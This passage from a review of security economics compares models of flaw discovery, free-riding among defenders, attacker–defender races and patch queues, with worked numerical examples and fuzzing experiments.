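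The four conditions are not enough, because the theorem also requires flaws whose difficulty varies widely and evenly enough to keep g close to 1. Anderson's later paper contains both the theorem and the million-flaw example. Both can be right because the exponent differs between them. More testing steadily helps in the program the theorem describes but barely helps in the example.

Opening a small program can help defenders more than attackers. If defenders test the earlier program with ten easily found flaws for 10,000 hours, an attacker with 1,000 hours has a 30% chance of success. If opening the program makes every flaw five times easier for both sides to find, the attacker's chance falls below 3%, because defenders remove nearly all the flaws before the attack begins. Defenders of the million-flaw product also benefit if searching becomes about 650 times more productive, which is why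 a thousandfold improvement helped Brian even though a fivefold one would hurt him.

The exponent g can also change during a program's life. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, work with evidence that the logarithms of flaws' failure rates follow a bell curve. If so, g starts below 1, reaches 1 as testing gets to the middle of the curve, and keeps rising as flaws of every kind become scarce. Openness would then favour attackers in a young program and defenders in a thoroughly tested one, and the theorem would hold when g is near 1.

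The available data showed the supply of vulnerabilities shrinking very slowly, if at all, which Anderson thought was consistent with the model. But an exponent near 0 would also produce a supply that hardly shrinks, and in that case openness would favour attackers.

### When openness helps one side more

The theorem assumes that openness speeds up both sides by the same factor. If it instead makes attackers A times faster and defenders D times faster, attackers' success rate changes by a factor of A/Dᵍ. Under the 1/t law, g = 1 and the factor is A/D. For example, if attackers who already work comfortably from compiled code became only twice as fast, while defenders who had been limited to trying inputs became five times as fast, attackers' success rate would fall to two-fifths of its former level. At g = 0.5, defenders would have to become 25 times faster to cancel a fivefold gain for attackers.

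Many vendors try to keep the benefit of openness for themselves by giving the source code only to their own testers. In the example with L = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, this would cut the attacker's chance from 1% to 0.2%. Anderson replies that a vendor has few testers of its own, and that the beta testers who try a product before its release soon contribute more to the testing. Fifty employees working for six months put in about 50,000 hours. Even if the source code makes each of those hours as effective as 100 hours of an outsider's testing, 20,000 beta testers will match the total after 250 hours each.

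Openness may also affect how much testing a program gets and how good its code is to begin with. Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, which would lower k. To estimate the size of such effects, Anderson compared Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users, and the extra testing should have made it 10 to 20 times as reliable. Since it clearly wasn't, Anderson inferred that Linux compensated with better code or more effective testing.

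The vulnerability counts don't support this inference. Under the 1/t law, a program with 20 times as many testers has one-twentieth of the failure rate per hour, but its testers put in 20 times as many hours, so they find the same number of flaws per year. Two programs of the same age and initial quality should therefore have similar yearly counts however many people use them, and equal counts of fifty are expected even if Linux has no advantage. For the same reason, yearly counts can't show whether an open program is more secure than a closed one.

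### How the symmetry breaks

The 1/t law describes a system after long testing, and openness can have a different effect before then. Suppose a vendor tests a closed program for 10,000 hours and then publishes the source code. With L = 5 and k = 1, the time an attacker needs to find a flaw drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000. Each further hour of open testing adds one hour to that time, so returning to 10,000 takes another 8,000 hours of testing. The loss becomes proportionally smaller in the long run. After 100,000 hours of open testing, the attacker needs 102,000 hours, compared with 110,000 if the program had stayed closed. But a company deciding whether to publish its code next month may care more about the first 8,000 hours.

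A new type of attack restarts reliability growth, because nobody has yet tested systems for the flaws it exploits. Anderson imagines a researcher publishing such an attack. Anyone can read the Linux source code to see whether it applies, while trying it on Windows means building test cases and debugging tools. Attackers can therefore reach a working exploit sooner on Linux, and defenders have had no chance to benefit from its openness. Delays in producing and installing fixes lengthen the attackers' lead.

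New code has a similar effect. If 95% of a program has had 100,000 hours of testing and a new 5% of equal quality has had only 1,000, the new part accounts for 84% of the failure rate. Brady and colleagues similarly conclude that reusable components improve a program only until the failures in its new code dominate. A program that keeps growing may never become more reliable, because each release adds about as much unreliability as testing has removed since the last. Source code also helps attackers see which parts are new. In theory L already includes that advantage, but Anderson acknowledges that it could matter in systems that depart from the ideal in other ways.

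The theorem treats flaws as independent, though finding one often teaches people how to find others. When stack overflows were common, attackers could write one tool that sent bad inputs to many programs. Defenders later used the shared cause to build compilers and analysis tools that blocked the whole class. Banks had a worse experience with the processors that protect cash machine PINs. No flaws were reported in these devices for some 20 years, mostly because hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective by 2005.

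The number of people looking for flaws can also rise suddenly. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who had no legal way to watch it, worked hard to break the scrambling. Anderson adds that hostile testers find far more security flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. This weakens the argument that beta testers' work quickly outweighs testing by the vendor's own staff. Beta testers mostly use a program as its designers intended, and 250 hours of writing letters in a word processor may include very few of the inputs an attacker would try.

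Finally, testers don't choose their tests at random. Brady and colleagues describe a common experience in software companies, in which one team tests a program until it seems reliable and a second team then quickly finds important bugs. The first team had removed flaws only from the parts of the program it used.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how much a mismatch between testing and use can raise a program's worst-case failure rate. In one example, a small program runs an opening section and then one of two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of inputs down the first branch and users later divide theirs evenly, the worst-case failure rate is 17 times what the tests implied. By Bishop's formula, an attacker who sends every input down the neglected branch raises it to 34 times what the tests implied. If testers had split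 their inputs evenly, the attacker's choice of branch would not have changed the worst-case rate.

Anderson's Wild West comparison suggests that attackers gain by concentrating on one spot, but he objects that if flaws are scattered at random, no part of a program is a better place to search than any other. That holds for an untested program, but once defenders have tested some parts more than others, the neglected parts have more flaws left, and an attacker who can guess which parts those are will find a flaw sooner. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubts that they would examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. Bishop thinks perfectly even testing is probably impossible for most real programs, but testing rarely used parts separately can narrow the gap.

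## Models of security that depends on many people

The models so far treat the defenders' effort as given. Brian's model, for example, gives him ten million hours of testing a year but leaves out who does the testing and why. In practice, programmers, testers, companies and users each decide how much effort to put in, and each may hope that somebody else will do the work, which economists call free-riding.

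### Three ways to combine effort

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining people's efforts. Anderson's *Security Engineering* retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall. The sea comes in through the laziest family's stretch, so the island's safety depends on its weakest link. A city under missile attack depends on its best shot, because one good shot by any defender is enough. Under the third rule, total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when a whole town helps thicken a single wall.

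Correct programming is a weakest-link task, because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability however careful the others are. Anderson and Moore suggest that testing depends on total effort. Anderson's example of best shot is a security architect, whose design can protect everything that other people build on it.

### Varian's two-person model

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out what people do under each rule. Two people put in efforts x₁ and x₂, and a function F combines them by taking the sum, the minimum or the maximum. The system works with probability P(F), which rises with F but by less and less. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ per unit of effort:

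Payoff to person i = P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

A pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium if neither person can gain by changing only their own effort. The social optimum is the pair that maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

Suppose Ann and Ben run companies that rely on the same software. A combined effort of F weeks keeps it safe with probability 1 − exp(−F). Safe software is worth $100,000 to Ann, and her work costs $10,000 a week. It is worth $400,000 to Ben, and his work costs $20,000 a week. Working alone, each would continue until another hour cost more than it was worth. Ann would stop after 2.3 weeks, when the software had a 90% chance of being safe, and Ben after 3.0 weeks, when it had a 95% chance. Ben would work longer because his benefit is 20 times his weekly cost, while Ann's is only 10 times hers.

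| Rule | Equilibrium | Chance of staying safe | Social optimum | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ben works 3.0 weeks, Ann none | 95% | Ann works 3.9 weeks, Ben none | 98% |
| Weakest link | Both work equally long, from 0 to 2.3 weeks | 0% to 90% | Both work 2.8 weeks | 94% |
| Best shot | Ben works 3.0 weeks or Ann works 2.3, the other none | 95% or 90% | Ann works 3.9 weeks, Ben none | 98% |

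Under total effort, Ann free-rides completely. If she did 2.3 weeks of work, Ben would top it up to 3.0. That is more security than Ann is willing to work for, so she would cut back, and Ben would make up the difference until she was doing nothing. Ben then does all the work, even though Ann's time costs half as much. He could fix this by paying her to do it. If Ann did the optimal 3.9 weeks, she would be about $36,000 worse off than if she free-rode, and Ben would be about $72,000 better off, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both.

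Nobody can free-ride under the weakest-link rule, but neither person gains by working longer than the other. They might both work 2.3 weeks, the most Ann is willing to work, or both do nothing.

Varian writes that the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost also does all the work under best shot, but that isn't always true. If Ann has already put in her 2.3 weeks, Ben can't add to them. He would have to do three weeks of his own, at a cost of $60,000, to make the software 5 percentage points safer, which is worth only $20,000 to him. He would take over regardless of what Ann did only if safe software were worth about $1 million to him.

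The order of moves matters too. If Ben can commit first to doing nothing, Ann has to do her 2.3 weeks. Under total effort, this lowers the chance of staying safe from 95% to 90% and leaves Ben $40,000 better off. Varian therefore recommends that the person with the lower ratio go first. Under the weakest-link rule, taking turns removes the bad equilibria, because whoever starts can work 2.3 weeks knowing that the other will match it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) found in laboratory tests that people who took turns behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while people who chose simultaneously followed the predictions only partly.

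The law could also change how much people work. Under total effort, a court could fine Ann $400,000, the value of Ben's loss, whenever the software failed. She would then work the optimal 3.9 weeks. Under the weakest-link rule, compensating Ben for every failure would leave him no reason to work. Varian proposes a negligence rule instead, under which anyone who works less than the optimal 2.8 weeks pays for the other's losses.

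### What happens as people join

Under total effort, ten people like Ann would together do no more work than one would alone, and the software would stay 90% safe. The optimum would rise to 99%, because each week of work would benefit ten people. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium would stay at 90%, which is also the optimum for identical people.

The results change when people have different costs or benefits. Suppose Carl joins Ann and Ben. He has as much to gain as Ann, but his work costs $50,000 a week, so he would stop once the software was 50% safe. His arrival lowers the best possible equilibrium from 90% to 50% under the weakest-link rule but has no effect under total effort. A newcomer whose benefit was 100 times the weekly cost would raise the total-effort result to 99% and leave the weakest-link result unchanged. Varian concludes that growing groups tend to become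 more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

Anderson and Moore infer that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. Anderson adds that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers. The advice is sensible, but it follows only loosely from Varian's model. In the model, extra testers help because one of them may have an unusually high ratio of benefit to cost, while the rest free-ride, but a company that pays its testers can get work from all of them. Having fewer programmers helps only if the careless ones are removed, since each remaining programmer has to write more of the same program.

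Expertise can make free-riding worse. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, compares naive players, who buy protection whenever their own expected loss exceeds its price, with experts, who also consider what the others will do. Each player's expected loss is a random number between 0 and 1 that the others don't know. In a best-shot game with six naive players and a price of 0.5, somebody buys protection 98% of the time. Replacing three of them with experts lowers this to 87.5%, and replacing five lowers it to 50%, because the experts count on the remaining naive players to buy it.

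Adding selfish experts did not raise the expected level of protection under any of the three rules, though experts who cooperated did much better. These experts are better only at understanding incentives, and protection costs them the same as everyone else, so the result does not show that technical skill is useless.

Internet providers face a similar choice. A provider could filter attack traffic from its own customers before the traffic congested other networks. But as Johnson and colleagues point out, the provider would risk blocking legitimate customers to help its competitors.

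### Backups and the weakest target

People can also prepare for a successful attack instead of trying to prevent one. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, let each player choose a level of protection e, such as a firewall, and a level of self-insurance s, such as backups, both between 0 and 1:

Payoff = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

Here M is the player's starting money, p is the chance of an attack and L is the loss. H is the group's joint protection under whichever rule applies, b is the price of full protection and c is the price of full insurance. Protection can help everyone in the group, while insurance, such as a backup, helps only its owner.

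Suppose the expected loss pL is $1,000, protection costs $100 and insurance costs $300. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone prefers insurance if the least careful player's protection is below 78%. This makes large groups fragile. If each player has a 1% chance of not protecting at all, the chance that at least one player doesn't is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. Under the total-effort rule, H is the group's average protection, so in a group of more than ten, a player who spends $100 on protection saves less than $100, even though everyone would gain if all players bought it.

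Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium with protection under best shot, because players keep switching between protecting and free-riding, but this holds only if all players must act alike. If they can act differently, one player protecting while the others do nothing is an equilibrium, as in Varian's model, though identical players have no obvious way to choose which of them protects.

They also introduce a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected players. This fits a spammer who needs computers to send mail from and doesn't care whose. Each player wants slightly more protection than the least protected player, so they keep raising their protection above one another's. If full protection can't save the least protected players, no set of fixed choices is stable.

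In a milder version of the game, full protection stops the attack. At the prices above, ten players would all buy it, for $1,000 in total. A central planner could spend little more than $300 by leaving one insured player unprotected as a decoy and giving the others a little protection. People therefore spend too much on protection in this game, whereas under total effort they usually spend too little. The decoy could even be a honeypot, a computer that defenders set up to attract attackers, but it would be useless against an attacker who can easily attack all ten.

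### When one lost target is enough

Attackers in these games don't plan a response to the defence. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models an attacker who also decides how much to spend. Attacker and defender simultaneously divide their spending among targets, and whoever spends more on a target wins it, with ties going to the defender. The attacker brings down a weakest-link network by winning any one of its n targets, but must win all of them to bring down a best-shot network.

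The defender has the advantage if the network's value to the defender is more than its value to the attacker multiplied by the network's exposure. The exposure is n for a weakest-link network and 1/n for a best-shot one.

Suppose a network is worth $1 million to the defender and $100,000 to the attacker. In a weakest-link network with five targets, the defender expects to keep $500,000 after losses and spending, and the attacker attacks half the time. In a best-shot network with five targets, the defender expects to keep $980,000 and the attacker attacks only 2% of the time. If the weakest-link network grows to 20 targets, the attacker always attacks, and the defender spends nothing on defence half the time and expects to keep nothing.

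The weakest-link network model makes the asymmetry claim precise. The attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, while a defender who spends anything must protect all of them. A defender with enough at stake can still have the advantage, as the five-target example shows.

The attacker concentrates on one target partly because the model assumes that the higher spender always wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast their result with an earlier model in which spending only improves the odds of winning, and the attacker strikes every target. They also report a laboratory test of both versions. Attackers chose a single target more than 80% of the time when the higher spender always won. When spending only improved the odds, they still chose a single target almost 45% of the time and attacked every target less than 30% of the time.

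### Are real systems chains?

Hoepman argues in *The Weakest Link Fallacy* that well-designed systems are never chains. Engineers build them with spare strength, as they do planes and bridges. A plane can land after losing an engine, for example. Similarly, a company may have a firewall, software that watches its network for intruders, and antivirus software on each computer. Hoepman prefers to compare security to a wall that people shoot at. Some holes are big enough to crawl through, but an attacker usually has to make several.

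Hoepman is right about layers, but the examples don't show that the weakest link is unimportant. Engines mostly fail by accident, whereas an attacker can look for the one entrance that all the layers leave uncovered. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of old, poorly protected computers that are worth little to their owners but let skilled attackers into the rest of the network.

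Kovenock and Roberson's model can represent both points because it allows several networks at once and adds up their exposures. Suppose the company has five entrances with one layer of defence each. Its exposure is 5, and with the values above it keeps $500,000. If every entrance gets a second layer that the attacker must also defeat, the exposure halves to 2.5 and the company keeps $750,000. One forgotten server with a single layer then adds 1 to the exposure, as much as two double-layered entrances, and reduces the amount to $650,000. This is still $150,000 more than the company kept without the second layers. These figures assume that no single flaw gets the attacker through both layers.

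The phrase "only as strong as the weakest link" fits an attacker's choice between entrances but doesn't fit the layers behind each entrance well. It is also too pessimistic when the attacker can't tell which entrance is weakest. The iterated weakest link model covers the case where defenders have this uncertainty.

### Finding, preventing and installing

Searching for flaws is closest to total effort. In the counting formula, a flaw's chance of surviving depends only on the total hours of searching, whoever does them. This fails when searchers differ in skill. The ten firms that audited Facebook's code all found the same shallow bugs, so a second firm of equal skill added less than its hours would suggest. When only one expert can recognise a flaw, the search is more like best shot. Under either rule, searchers are tempted to free-ride, which could leave open source code unread and gives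 companies a reason to pay bounties.

Preventing flaws is a weakest-link task when any programmer's mistake can reach users. Companies can avoid this by having a second programmer review each change, so that a mistake gets through only when both people miss it. A compiler that blocks a whole class of memory errors goes further, because one team's work then protects careless programmers as well as careful ones. Preventing those errors then becomes a best-shot task, which may be cheaper than trying to make every programmer equally careful.

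Writing a security patch is a best-shot problem, since a single good patch can serve every user. Installing it is a weakest-link problem inside a company where one unpatched computer lets an intruder reach the others. Across the internet, installing patches is closer to the weakest-target game if criminals want a few easy victims, and to total effort if they want to take over as many machines as possible to flood a website with traffic.

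Free-riding is likely in that last case because the machines' owners don't suffer most of the damage. Anderson and Moore recount Varian's 2000 observation that a computer owner might spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on a company like Microsoft.

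## Models in which attacker and defender respond to each other

In Anderson's example, Paddy searches for 1,000 hours a year however well Brian defends the product. A real attacker might give up if the search stopped being worthwhile, or search harder because the defender was catching up. Defenders respond too, often by fixing whatever attackers have just used. A defence that looks useless under the counting formula can be worthwhile in a model that includes these responses, because a defence too weak to stop a determined attacker may still deter that attacker from trying.

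### Waiting to see where attacks come

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's iterated weakest link model describes a defender who faces several threats and doesn't know which is cheapest for the attacker. In each round of the game, the defender decides which threats, if any, to protect against, and the attacker, who knows what every attack would cost, uses the cheapest one still open. The defender therefore learns from each attack where the weakest link was.

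After British banks introduced chip checks in shops and cash machines, criminals cloned British cards and used the copies at foreign cash machines that lacked the check. Fraud on purchases made without the card present also rose far more than forecast, and many banks responded by giving out card readers that verify a PIN for online transactions.

A simplified version of the model shows when waiting pays. Suppose there are n routes into a system, closing one costs C, and k of the routes are cheap enough for the attacker to bother with. Closing everything in advance costs nC. A defender who waits suffers k attacks, each costing L, and closes k routes, for a total of k(L + C). Waiting is cheaper if

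kL < (n − k)C

In other words, the losses from attacks have to be smaller than the savings on routes that nobody would have used.

Suppose a system has ten attack routes, each costs $50,000 to close, and each attack causes $80,000 in losses. Closing every route in advance costs $500,000. If the attacker would use three routes, waiting to close each one until it is attacked costs $390,000. If the attacker would use six, waiting costs $780,000. A defender who knew the three routes in advance could close them for $150,000, which is less than either approach costs without that knowledge. Waiting also loses its advantage if late repairs cost much more than early ones. If closing a route after an attack costs $100,000, the three-route total rises to $540,000, more than the cost of closing every route in advance.

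Low spending on security can therefore be sensible, provided that the defender notices the first attacks and can survive them.

### A race to find one flaw

In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker already knows every route. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) instead has the attacker search for a flaw and decide how much to spend on searching. The model was written for AI systems, but the game would fit other software too. The paper also includes theorems on whether testing can eventually cover every attack.

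In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Here the defender commits to a discovery rate m and a repair rate u. The attacker then chooses effort a, which costs c per unit and finds the flaw at rate ra, where r is the attacker's search productivity. If the defender finds the flaw first, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker gains v per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/u on average.

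The attacker's best choice follows in four steps:

1. When two searches run at constant rates, the attacker finishes first with probability ra/(ra + m).
2. Finishing first is worth v/u on average, so the attacker's expected payoff is (v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.
3. One more unit of effort adds about (v/u) × rm/(ra + m)² to the expected gain. This is largest at a = 0, where it equals vr/(mu). If even the first unit gains no more than it costs, the attacker stays away. The defender therefore deters the attack if mu ≥ vr/c.
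4. Otherwise the attacker adds effort until the gain from another unit equals c, which happens when ra + m = √(vrm/(cu)). The chance of a compromise is then 1 − √(muc/(vr)).

Suppose access to a system is worth $1 million a year to an attacker, and each $10,000 buys enough searching to find the flaw once a year on average. Then vr/c is 100. If the defender would take three months on average to find the flaw (m = 4) and just under six weeks to repair a compromise (u = 9), the product mu is 36. The chance of a compromise is 1 − √0.36, or 40%, and the attacker spends about $27,000 on the search.

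If repair becomes twice as fast, mu rises to 72 and the chance of compromise falls to about 15%. Repair starts only after the attacker has got in, so it lowers this chance only by making the attack less attractive. The attacker's spending drops to about $7,000. The expected time under compromise falls from 16 days to 3; it would have fallen only to 8 if the attacker had kept searching as hard as before. Repair within about two weeks (u = 25) would deter the attack altogether.

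Doubling the discovery rate instead would also cut the chance to 15%, but the expected time under compromise would be 6 days, because each compromise would last as long as before.

Attackers sometimes respond to a better defence by trying harder. If the defender in this example had started with a discovery rate of 1, the attacker would have spent about $23,000 and succeeded 70% of the time. Raising the rate to 4 would then have increased the attacker's spending but cut the chance of success to 40%. So a rise in attack activity is poor evidence that a defence is failing.

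The importance of repair depends on the assumption that the attacker keeps profiting for as long as access lasts. That fits a criminal who rents out hijacked computers. If the attacker wants to copy one file, worth V, repair after the theft makes no difference, and the same reasoning gives a deterrence condition of m ≥ Vr/c. Improving the defence also deters attackers only if they can see the improvement.

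### When deterrence costs too much

A defender who could deter every attack may be better off not doing so. Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence is worth the cost only if raising the discovery rate by one costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. If a year of compromise costs the defender in the example $2 million and the repair rate stays at 9, the limit is $10,000.

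If the price is $12,500, the choices look like this:

| Discovery rate | Extra spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | $0 | 40% | $88,900 | $88,900 |
| 7.1 | $38,900 | 20% | $44,400 | $83,300 |
| 11.1 (deterrence) | $88,900 | 0% | $0 | $88,900 |

The defender does best by halving the risk and then stopping, because each further increase in the discovery rate prevents less damage than the last. At prices above about $16,700, the defender should buy no extra discovery.

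Counting compromises can be misleading when the defender invests in both discovery and repair. If repair gets cheaper, the defender's best response may be to invest more in repair and less in discovery, leaving mu unchanged. Compromises are then as frequent as before but shorter. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the chance of a compromise is 58% whether or not the defender can invest in repair, but having that option cuts the expected time under compromise by more than half. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters illustrative, and nobody has measured a real attacker's v, r and c well enough to say which side of the threshold a particular system is on.

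### Flaws that wait for repair

The race model covers one flaw at a time, but a maintainer may have hundreds waiting to be patched. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats these flaws as a queue. Flaws arrive, the defender patches them at a fixed total rate, and attackers exploit them at a rate proportional to the number waiting. A flaw leaves the queue once it is patched or exploited.

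In the paper's example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch 2.5. The paper reports 2.06 exploits per unit of time without AI. This rises to 8.24 if AI makes arrivals, patching and exploitation four times faster, and to 13.23 if the defender has no AI. These numbers can't be right, because in the long run flaws have to leave the queue as fast as they arrive. If five arrive and the defender patches at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5. The model's assumptions give about 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits per unit of time in the three cases. Exploits still become four times as frequent when both sides have AI, and they become seven times as frequent when only attackers do.

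The fourfold increase comes from the assumption that AI also quadruples the supply of flaws. Half of all flaws end in an exploit both before and after the change. If AI sped up patching and exploitation but five flaws still arrived per unit of time, the defender could patch ten, and exploits would fall to about 0.1. The model also has attackers eventually exploit every flaw the defender doesn't patch, although in practice they exploit only a small fraction.

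Yun and colleagues fitted a more general version of their queue to data on 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open source projects. They measured arrival rates and repair times from the dates when each flaw was found and fixed, but the attack rates and AI multipliers are illustrative. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) uses the same kind of dates to estimate an organisation's patching capacity, which could make the defender's half of such models easier to calibrate.

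In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, doubling both sides' capability made the expected number of exploits infinite. In its model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, then leaves after exploiting it. The number of attackers can therefore grow exponentially, while the chance that the flaw is still unpatched shrinks exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attackers that the expected number of exploits becomes infinite, even though most flaws cause little trouble.

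That result depends on the example's assumption that doubling the attackers' capability doubles the rate at which they attract others but doesn't change how long each one takes over an exploit. If they also worked twice as fast, they would leave sooner, and the paper's formula would give 6.6 expected exploits per flaw, compared with 34 before either side improved. It is doubtful that attackers really leave, since one person with hundreds of AI agents can keep attacking. The paper cites a 2026 campaign of this kind against PaperCut, a print management program, which compromised at least 440 installations. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the expected number of exploits stays finite.

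Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, asks what happens if AI speeds up discovery but not repair. A team that can fix 100 flaws a month and currently hears of 25 could handle a fourfold increase, but beyond that its backlog would keep growing. In simulations of 260 connected systems, using entirely synthetic inputs, faster discovery increased both the backlog and the amount of compromise. With discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling repair capacity lowered a weighted measure of compromised systems to 0.66, compared with 0.83 from weakening the connections between systems by 60%. The paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that weakening connections can work better than faster repair.

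Much of the danger in the simulation's results also comes from its assumption that only reported flaws add to the risk. In the simulation, a hidden flaw is harmless until a defender discovers it. This would be reasonable if attackers learned about flaws mainly from defenders' reports. But if attackers can find hidden flaws themselves, as in the race model, a defender's discovery may add little risk even when the repair is delayed.

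A surge in discovery also ends eventually. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and programmers add ten a month. Each month, defenders find 1% of the hidden flaws and can fix up to 20. If discovery becomes ten times faster, about 100 reports a month arrive at first. The backlog peaks at about 580 after 22 months and clears about seven and a half years after the surge begins. By then, reports are back to ten a month and only 100 flaws remain hidden. Faghani also distinguishes a temporary shock from the lasting flow of new flaws.

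### What happens as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model, a program has N flaws, and the two sides search independently with enough effort to find A and D of them. The attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because most of the flaws they find are ones the defender has missed, but eventually helps defenders, because they miss few flaws.

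Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can defend the whole border. They doubted it would hold for missile attacks on a ship, because defensive missiles would get in each other's way long before they could block every path. The pattern requires that the defender can eventually cover everything, which in software means finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

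Passing the turning point may also do little to help the defender. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the number of zero-days starts to fall once each side has found 500. But when each side has found 900, the attacker can still expect to have 90 zero-days, and one may be enough for a successful attack.

The race model gives a different result. If better tools double both r and m, the two changes cancel and the chance of a compromise in the earlier example stays at 40%. If repair also becomes twice as fast, the chance falls to 15%. Once all three rates reach about 2.8 times their original values, the attacker gives up. In this model, investment by both sides never helps the attacker, and it helps the defender only if some of it speeds up repair.

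The models disagree partly because they treat time differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a single round, so a flaw that both sides find counts as safe even if the attacker found it months earlier. They suspected more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not studied this in depth. The table applies the counting formula to ten flaws over one year, with both sides searching equally fast.

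| How often each side would find a given flaw, per year | Flaws only the attacker knows at the end of the year | Flaws the attacker found first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 times | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 times | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 times | less than 0.001 | 5.0 |

The number of flaws that only the attacker knows rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. The number that the attacker found first rises to half of the total and stays there, but faster searching by both sides shortens the attacker's lead to an average of about five weeks in the last row. That is ample time to copy a file, though of little use for running a network of hijacked computers for years.

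Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their model to automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. They thought the short-term effect was ambiguous, because more searching might help attackers at first, while more overlap between the two sides' findings would help defenders. They expected defenders to win in the long run if defenders' tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new flaws appeared.

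*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the scaling argument to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. In the race example, doubling the attacker's search productivity while the defender's stays the same raises the chance of a compromise from 40% to 58%.

An AI company can influence this by choosing who gets a new model first. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a company sets a release policy, and attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch a set of flaws with the capabilities the policy gives them. The company weighs how much a delay would protect defenders against what it would lose by releasing the model later. The race example shows why a head start could help the defender. If only the defender has tools that double the speed of discovery and repair, mu rises from 36 to 144, well above the 100 needed for deterrence. Once the attacker's searches are also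 twice as productive, the threshold rises to 200 and attacks resume, with a 15% chance of success.

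## Controlled experiments on searching for flaws

These models take into account how quickly extra searching stops turning up new flaws and how often two searchers find the same flaws. Both are hard to observe in ordinary use, but researchers can measure them by keeping a set of programs fixed and varying only the search.

### The cost of the next flaw

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most runs lasted six hours and the longest lasted three months. Twenty-five of the programs contained known vulnerabilities, so Böhme and Falk could count how many the fuzzers found.

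Each additional vulnerability took exponentially more machines. Roughly, if doubling the machines turns up one more flaw, the flaw after that requires doubling them again. Finding the same flaws faster requires only proportionally more machines, so twice as many find them in half the time. At that rate, 512 machines need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in almost six hours.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing all the times from single-machine runs by 512, which assumes that the machines instantly share every useful input. The proportional speed-up therefore follows from the method, but the exponential increase in machines needed to find more flaws depends on when the flaws turned up in the original runs. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs gained far less than 32 that did, so real machines would probably do worse than the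 estimate.

The explanation comes from ecology. A fuzzer samples a program's inputs much as a biologist samples insects in a forest, where a few species are common and most are rare. Doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding a particular flaw, until that flaw is likely to be found. But if each flaw is half as common as the one before, each doubling makes only one more flaw likely to be found. Simulations with a thousand species of very different rarity reproduced the pattern. It disappears if all flaws are equally rare, as in Anderson's million-bug product, where a search twice as long finds twice as many flaws until few remain.

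The pattern is the 1/t law in another form, so the exponent g is 1 and openness would help both sides equally. In three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL, inputs that reached new code became scarce even faster, which corresponds to a g above 1. However, an input can reach new code without exposing a flaw, and progress can also speed up again. Partway through the three-month run on the program libxml2, AFL suddenly began covering new code faster.

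### When the defender searches first

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who then runs 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug, and that an attacker with 250 million machines finds at most five.

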